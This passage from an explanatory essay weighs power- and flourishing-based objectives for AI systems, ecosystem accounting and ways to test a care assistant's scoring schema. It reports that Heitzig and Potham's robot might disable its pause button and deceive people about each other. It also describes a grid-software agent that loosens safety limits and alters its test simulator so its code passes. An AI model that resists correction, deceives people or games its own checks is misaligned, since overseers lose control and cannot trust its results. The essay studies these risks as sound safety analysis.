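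Heitzig and Potham want to protect a person's last choice between two options, which is 1 bit. They prove that when everyone has 1 bit, no gain to *k* other people can make up for one person losing theirs if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, the value in the 2025 paper, this guarantee holds only against gains to one other person. Suppose three people have two options each. If one of them loses a choice and the other two go from two options to five, the sum inside the logarithm falls from 1.5 to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so *P* rises. Protecting that person against gains to a million others would take a ξ of about 20, and *P* would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power. A floor would protect each person however many others stood to gain.

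*L* aggregates over time much as *P* aggregates over people. When η and ρ are both 1 and there is no discounting, two steps at 2 bits each score higher than one step at 4 bits and one at 0. The axioms for this stage also allow formulas that reward unevenness and risk or are unaffected by them. Heitzig and Potham chose the cautious version because they wanted the robot to avoid both.

The last row of the table is soft maximisation. With β = 5, the robot is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to choose an action worth 1 bit more than another, but only 1.4 times as likely to choose one worth 0.1 bits more. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. Soft maximisation protects against small errors better than large ones. If a faulty model makes a harmful action look 4 bits better than the alternative, the robot is about a million times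 as likely to choose the harmful action.

### What the robot would do

The 2026 paper proves four results about small, simplified situations.

The robot's obedience comes from committing in advance to how it will respond to orders, for example by labelling its buttons accurately. It gains from this because people can plan better when they know what it will do. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single, perfectly rational person, the best commitment is never worse than making none.

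The robot also asks for confirmation, since people make mistakes and some orders have effects that can't be undone. Suppose a person presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time and γ is 0.99. Acting at once gives a capability of 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.964, but asking twice lowers it to 0.958 because of the delay, so the robot asks once.

The third result is that Heitzig and Potham's robot limits how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes with long menus. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible. Theirs offers about (*e*^*b* − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1), where *b* measures how reliably the person picks what they want. With *b* = 3 and ζ = 2, it offers 19. The person would then get the option they wanted only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent on a menu of five. The longer menu still scores higher, with 2.4 bits against 1.8,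 but many users would probably prefer the shorter one.

The fourth result, on accepting correction, is less reassuring. The robot usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would end its help for good. It may disable the pause button too. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button working only if it expects people to press it less than about one time in eleven. The more useful the robot thinks it is, the stronger its reason to prevent a pause, so a system that overrated its own help would be especially hard to correct.

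Heitzig and Potham also argue, without formal proof, that the robot would split resources equally between two people unless power rises very steeply with resources, follow social norms that help people reach their goals, and withhold dangerous tools from anyone likely to misuse them. They expect some worrying behaviour too. The robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also deceive people about each other. For example, if each neighbour would save water only if they believed the others were doing the same, the robot could gain by telling them all that the others were saving water before it was true. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for creating false beliefs.

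The only experiment with the objective is in the 2025 paper. A robot shared a small grid with one simulated person, who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the reward can produce useful help, but an experiment with one person couldn't test how power is shared between people.

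### The dispute over counting options

For goals that people can reach with certainty, individual power ranks situations by the number of goals. Economists have argued about this rule since 1990, when Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu derived it from three axioms for ranking sets of options by freedom. Under the first axiom, all sets containing just one option offer equal freedom. Under the second, two options offer more freedom than either alone. Under the third, adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change their order. Counting the options is the only rule that satisfies all three.

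Pattanaik and Xu doubted the rule because it implies that a second car differing only in colour adds as much freedom as a train. Sen objected mainly that counting options leaves out their value. Under the rule, a person choosing among three dreadful lives has as much freedom as a person choosing among three excellent ones, which is hard to accept if freedom means being able to live in ways one has reason to value.

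This objection applies to Heitzig and Potham's first axiom, under which it doesn't matter which goals a person can reach. Suppose a robot can either open a village clinic or stock the shop with 16 flavours of crisps. If the list of goals counts seeing a doctor as one goal and eating each flavour as a separate goal, stocking the crisps makes more goals reachable today.

The long-term formula partly addresses this, because someone who gets treatment can go on to reach many other goals. It works well for health, literacy and money, which open up further options, but badly for things people value for their own sake. Helping a man visit a dying friend may open up no further options, yet it may matter more to him than anything in the shop.

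Another answer is to count only goals that people plausibly have. Pattanaik and Xu similarly proposed in 1998 to count only options that a reasonable person might choose. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could learn which goals people are likely to hold and weight them accordingly. Both changes would help with the crisps, but they would bring back the judgements about people's aims that the objective was meant to avoid.

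### The goal list and the model of the person

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the result depends on how finely the list divides goals. If the designer had listed "eat crisps" as one goal, the shop would lose its advantage over the clinic. They therefore consider replacing the list with every possible state of the world, or every possible course of events. This takes the choice away from the designer, but if each of the 512 histories of the useless board of switches counts as a goal, the board again beats the actions that lead to the four goals the person cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot rewarded for capability can game the choice of goal list.

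The robot's model of the person matters as much. A robot that assumes *b* = 3 offers 19 options, but if the person's true *b* is 2, they get what they want only 29 per cent of the time. The score would not reveal the mistake, because the robot calculates it from the same model. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce models that are convenient but wrong, and call for independent teams to look for such failures.

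Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead propose a check that uses records of real interactions to compare how often people reach their goals with how often they would reach them by chance. They recommend it only for monitoring, because "rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement". The check also needs someone to record each person's goal, which the robot never learns.

### People who don't gain from more options

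More options don't always make someone better off. A gambler may ask a casino to bar him, and the long-term formula could support this if gambling would otherwise ruin him. The formula is less suited to an employee who doesn't want to be reachable in the evening, because removing that option frees her from pressure but may not open up any others. Large commitments pose a similar problem. Someone who becomes a parent or enters a monastery gives up many possible lives on purpose, and a robot rewarded for keeping options open would have a reason to delay such commitments. Heitzig and Potham prove that the robot eventually obeys in their confirmation example, but each extra request still takes up the person's time.

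Under this measure, pain lowers a person's score only if it reduces what they can do later. Suppose an infant can't influence anything and the list has two goals, being comfortable and being in pain. The infant scores log₂ (1 + 0) = 0 bits whether it is certain to be comfortable or certain to be in pain. Because *P* gives most weight to people with little power, the infant would count heavily in the total, but the robot would get no direct reward for soothing it.

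The formulas add up only humans' power, so animals don't count. If they included animals, human power would hardly affect the result, because a million caged hens with 0 bits each would add a million to the sum inside *P*, while a person with at least 0 bits adds no more than 1.

Each new person also lowers the formula's score, *P*. Two people who can each reach 16 goals give *P* = 3, but adding a third with the same options lowers *P* to about 2.4. If the sum leaves out people who have died, a death raises *P*. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems of population ethics to arise but don't resolve them.

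### London and Heidari's account of benefit

London and Heidari also build on Sen, but they judge which options matter. They start from a list of basic capabilities, Nussbaum's ten, and set a minimum for each. A person has real freedom if at least one way of living open to them meets every minimum. An AI system must never take away the last such way of living. It must also leave the person able to live at least as well, by their own considered values, as they could before.

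A system that meets these two conditions is permissible but not necessarily beneficial. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only adds options. Their example is a smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for a phone to play music. A benefit is meaningful if it improves the person's basic capabilities or helps them pursue what they care about most. The 16 flavours of crisps would normally be a weak benefit, while the clinic would be a meaningful one for anyone whose health fell below the minimum. The employee who wants her evenings free could also gain from losing an option, provided the choice reflected her considered plans.

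This account handles Sen's three dreadful lives correctly, but it requires more information. People have to agree on the list and the minimums, and the system has to know a person's considered values, which can differ from what they click on. Heitzig and Potham avoided such lists because the lists are hard to compile and an AI system would need a deep understanding of what they mean. London and Heidari limit their model to adults competent to make their own decisions, so it doesn't yet cover infants either.

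London and Heidari's account is also hard to turn into a reward. It scores a life separately on each thing the person values, such as work and family, so a developer who wants a single number would have to add weights that they deliberately left out. They say they do not currently intend anyone to automate their criteria, and offer them as a shared vocabulary for AI designers and ethicists.

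## Choosing what the schema is for and testing it first

A schema is under much less pressure when it serves as a shared vocabulary for designers than when it serves as a training objective, so an author should decide what the schema is for before judging whether a draft is good enough.

Suppose a council plans to lend an AI assistant to older people who live alone. The assistant would chat, give reminders, and arrange visits and transport. The council drafts a schema with three dimensions: health, safety and contact with others. The table lists five ways the council could use the draft, from the weakest pressure to the strongest.

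| Use | What happens | Errors it tolerates | Who can notice them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing conditions | The council publishes a yearly picture of how older residents live | Gaps and rough figures, if the council states them | Any reader who knows the residents |
| Auditing a system | An auditor compares residents with and without the assistant | Errors that affect both groups equally | The auditor, the supplier and residents' families |
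| Setting floors | The supplier must act when someone misses too much medicine | Most errors well above the floor, but few near it | Carers who see someone in trouble above the floor |
| Ranking options | Staff see care plans in order of score and choose one | Errors smaller than the gap between the plans | Staff, if they have time and know the person |
| Rewarding the system | Training reinforces whatever raises the score | Only errors the system cannot exploit | Nobody, unless someone also measures other things |

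A schema can come to have more influence than anyone decided to give it. If busy staff always accept the top-ranked plan, the ranking works much like a reward, because the supplier will learn to design plans that rank first.

The purpose also determines what to measure. Coyle and Wdowin explain that national accounts need exchange values, but judging whether a policy benefits society requires shadow prices. A figure can therefore be correct for one use and wrong for another. For example, the average land values that led the Lake Malawi agent to urban sprawl came from a study meant to describe the world's ecosystems.

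### How often ecosystem accounts change decisions

Governments have mostly made little or no use of ecosystem valuations. Pascual and colleagues found that fewer than 5 per cent of published studies report any uptake. Studies meant to support a decision or design a policy were more likely to report it than studies meant only to inform. Economic valuations were not significantly more likely to report uptake than valuations in other units, which weakens the argument that governments will ignore nature until it has a price.

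The 5 per cent figure measures reporting, so actual use may be higher. Researchers often publish before officials decide anything, and few check later whether their work was used. A 2026 review, *Where is natural capital being used in policy making*, found 168 cases in 52 countries where work on natural capital or ecosystem services reportedly influenced policy. The review looked for cases of influence, so it can't show how often governments ignored such work. It also found few details of how they had used it. Clarke, Sakata and Barahona (2023), in *Public policy uses of the SEEA stocks and flows accounts*, quote an earlier finding that the use of the UN's core environmental accounts in government decisions was "still more an exception than the rule".

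One reason is that statisticians often compiled accounts before anyone had asked for them. *How Natural Capital Accounting/SEEA Experimental Ecosystem Accounting Supports Policy Making* (Edens, 2020) reports that early accounts often developed independently of their intended users. EU law already required Finland to produce ecosystem accounts when the Finnish innovation fund Sitra brought together 18 organisations in autumn 2025 to find decisions that could use them.

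Accounts did change policy in Guatemala and the Netherlands, and neither case depended on a price. Guatemala's accounts showed that 95 per cent of the wood and other products taken from forests left without any official control. The national forest institute then received a 20 per cent budget increase, and campaigners won a proposal for a law against uncontrolled felling, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Guatemala All Set to Update Their Ecosystem Accounts*. The source is the accounting programme itself, but the accounts plausibly contributed to these changes because the figure identified a specific failure that an agency could fix. Edens reports that carbon accounts in the Netherlands showed that sinking soils emitted more greenhouse gas than people had thought, and that this affected how the country manages water levels.

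If a policy changes after an ecosystem account is published, the timing alone is weak evidence that the account influenced the change. Ecosystem accounts for the Central Highlands of Victoria, in Australia, suggested that gains in water and stored carbon would outweigh the losses from ending native timber production. Commercial logging in the area's state forests stopped on 1 January 2024, according to Environmental Justice Australia, but campaigners had also been fighting the logging in court.

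Weak use probably did protect the accounts from gaming. The negative value of the UK's water supply, for example, gave nobody a reason to supply less. Biodiversity units and forest carbon credits, which people can sell, attracted much more strategic behaviour. The comparison is imperfect, since researchers look for gaming mainly where money is at stake. Weak use also had a drawback, because an account can't help protect a marsh if nobody reads it.

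China's Gross Ecosystem Product (GEP) adds up the value of ecosystem services in a region. Development Asia's *Harnessing Natural Capital Accounting for Sustainable Development* reports trials in more than 150 counties. GEP is used partly to evaluate local governments, so officials have a reason to raise the figure, either by restoring wetlands or by choosing generous assumptions. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that officials there had falsified economic data for years, so auditors would be wise to check GEP figures against independent measurements of the land.

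Mexico has also turned an account into a target. Edens reports that the country's environment programme aimed to cut the cost of environmental damage from 6.9 per cent of GDP in 2011 to 4.5 per cent by 2018. That percentage can fall while the damage grows, if the economy grows faster.

### How much a fixed objective would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the strongest use, in which a very capable agent maximises a fixed score. Its results cover objectives that, like most flourishing scores, depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about.

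In this model, the designer's true preferences give every outcome (a complete course of events) a value between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent a proxy for these preferences. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, *V*†, which lies between two benchmarks. The first, *V*₀, is the best result available from a plan chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result when a capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. Such an agent may make the world uninhabitable, so the model is meant for cases where this benchmark is near zero and far below *V*₀.

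Theorem 1 says that an agent can stay at or above the threshold only if the proxy contains at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

(1 ÷ *p*) × [*V*† log₂(*V*† ÷ ε) + (1 − *V*†) log₂((1 − *V*†) ÷ (1 − ε))]

Here ε is the second benchmark plus half the standard deviation of its results. The other quantity, *p*, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most reachable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face.

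The bracket reflects how hard it is to identify one acceptable outcome. Dividing by *p* reflects the need to describe several, because the agent may be unable to reach any given one. If each acceptable outcome is reachable one time in a thousand, the designer needs to list roughly a thousand of them. With *V*† = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits, so if *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. A person who picks the better of two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion such choices.

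The theorem assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so learning that a resident hated being kept indoors on Monday would reveal nothing about Tuesday. Theorem 2 relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups with equal value, where *p* becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that *p* could stay tiny, but they assume that an agent can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none of them. That seems doubtful for broad groups, because an assistant that can't produce one exact sequence of events can often still produce some day on which a resident is safe and sees a friend. If *p* were one half, the bound in the example would be only 8 bits. That wouldn't prove the objective safe, but the theorem would no longer show that writing a safe one is impractical. The result therefore depends on how well a system can generalise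 from what it knows about people's preferences.

Their example is an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer could forbid both tricks once somebody had thought of them, but could not list every other trick in advance.

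### Optimising less

As a remedy, Marklund and colleagues propose limiting the agent's capability. In their third theorem, the agent gains from a higher proxy reward but is penalised for moving away from harmless, uninformed behaviour. They prove that if some harmless plans are better than others, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength will do better than *V*₀, however little information the designer can supply. The theorem gives no method for finding that strength and doesn't guarantee that a particular flourishing score has one. Developers already apply similar limits when they keep a trained model close to the model they started from, or stop training early. Either way, they give up some of the good that a stronger system could do.

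Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any option that is good enough. For example, a program might stop searching once it finds a care plan that scores at least 90. It doesn't have to reach 100, but it may still return an extreme plan, because such plans also score above 90.

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with extreme plans more directly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it as drawing an option from the top *q* share of a base distribution ranked by expected utility. For the council, the base distribution could be the plans that experienced carers would write. The program would rank them by score and pick one at random from the top 10 per cent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, where a random choice is very likely to be safe.

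A plan can become at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was among the carers. The next table shows the gains and risks of a smaller *q* if scores follow a bell curve.

| Share of plans kept (*q*) | Average score, in standard deviations above the carers' average | Largest possible increase in the chance of a disastrous plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 10 times |
| 1% | 2.7 | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1,000 times |

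Lowering *q* from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises the score by half but makes the possible risk ten times as large. Suppose one in 100,000 of the carers' plans would be disastrous. With *q* at 1 per cent, up to one in 1,000 of the program's plans could be disastrous. If it writes a weekly plan for each of 1,000 residents, it could cause up to 52 disasters a year, while the carers would cause about one every two years. The program would also never find a good plan that no carer would write, and it would repeat any fault that the carers share. Quantilisation suits a system that makes occasional choices among familiar options better than one that makes thousands of choices or looks for new treatments.

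### What a contract leaves unsaid

People face a similar problem when they hire someone. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that almost no contract covers every situation. The parties can't imagine everything that might happen, writing it all down would cost too much, and a court couldn't verify some of the events. The paper argues that rewards for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons, so designers should expect gaps even after careful work.

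In their example, a worker is paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Law and custom add this implied term to the worker's contract but not to a robot's reward, so a robot rewarded for each box knocks the vase over.

A rule against breaking vases wouldn't solve the general problem. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, the vase may not matter, unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would judge wrong in a given situation, and to count that judgement against an action. The designer would then have less to write in advance than with a fixed objective. But predicted disapproval is another proxy. A system could lower it by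 hiding the broken vase, and in many places people disagree about what is wrong.

Contract economics is also useful for deciding which indicators to reward. Paying teachers for test results can lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. A council that can count pills precisely but can barely measure friendship may likewise do better rewarding pill-taking only weakly, or not at all.

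### Five tests for a draft

The failures of earlier metrics suggest five tests that an author could run before giving a schema a stronger use. They are a proposal, not an established standard. The council's draft scores each resident from 0 to 100 on three indicators and averages them:

- health: the percentage of prescribed doses taken on time
- safety: 100 points, minus 25 for each fall in the past three months
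- contact: 10 points for each hour of conversation a week, up to 100.

Joan, who is 82, takes 80 per cent of her doses on time. She fell once on the way to her lunch club, and she talks to people for seven hours a week. She scores 80, 75 and 70 on these three measures, an average of 75.

The council should begin by searching for lives that score well but people would reject. Carers and residents can invent some, and an AI model can generate more. In one, Joan gives up her lunch club and stays at home. She takes 90 per cent of her doses, never falls and chats to the assistant for ten hours a week. This life scores 97, although Joan would hate it. The draft doesn't require conversation to be with a person. If the council counts only conversation with people, and Joan has four hours of it a week, the score drops to 77. That is still higher than her present life's score, so the council has to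 keep looking.

This result depends on the weights and on which indicators are listed. Staying in scores higher when the three indicators have equal weight, but going out scores higher if safety gets less than about 29 per cent and the other two share the rest equally. The council could also add an indicator for independence, with 20 points for each outing that Joan chooses to make. She makes three a week now and would make one if she stayed in. With four equal weights, going out scores 71 and staying in scores 63, and staying in scores higher only if safety gets more than 44 per cent of the weight. Whether to include outings therefore matters more than small changes in the weights, and residents should help to decide it.

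Next, a second team should assess Joan without seeing the first team's answers. Suppose it counts a stumble against the kitchen counter as another fall and leaves out two hours of chat with shopkeepers. Her score drops from 71 to 60. This 11-point drop is larger than the 9-point gap between her two ways of living, so staff shouldn't rely on the score to choose between them. A clear definition of a fall would help, just as clearer definitions might help the ecologists who graded the same grassland differently. The disagreement over the chats with shopkeepers is harder to settle, because the teams may disagree about what counts as company. An audit of hundreds of residents could still use the score if each team assessed a random mix of people with and without the assistant.

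The council should also hold back some indicators from training, such as how many people Joan could phone in the middle of the night. Suppose the council gives the assistant to 100 residents chosen at random from 200. After six months, their average score on the trained indicators has risen by 12 points more than the other group's, but the average number of people they could phone has fallen from three to two, with no change in the other group. The council learns from interviews that the assistant filled residents' weeks with calls from volunteers, and that they stopped ringing their friends. Judged by the trained indicators alone, the assistant would have looked like a success. Someone other than the supplier should keep the held-back figures, so that they don't become targets too.

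Finally, the council needs a revision date and a way to appeal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes leave contracts incomplete on purpose, planning to renegotiate once they know more or to let a third party settle disputes. The score could expire after six months unless the council votes to renew it. The council would also need to check the held-back indicators more often, since an assistant can change someone's habits within weeks.

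An appeal can reveal problems that averages hide. Suppose Joan tells the assistant that she enjoys her own company and wants fewer calls. Fewer calls lower her score, so an assistant trained to raise it may keep arranging calls she doesn't want. The draft can't distinguish chosen solitude from loneliness. Joan should be able to reach a named council officer who can change her score or switch it off within two days. People with dementia may be unable to appeal, and others may stay silent because they fear losing the service, so the officer should also visit a random sample of residents who have never complained.
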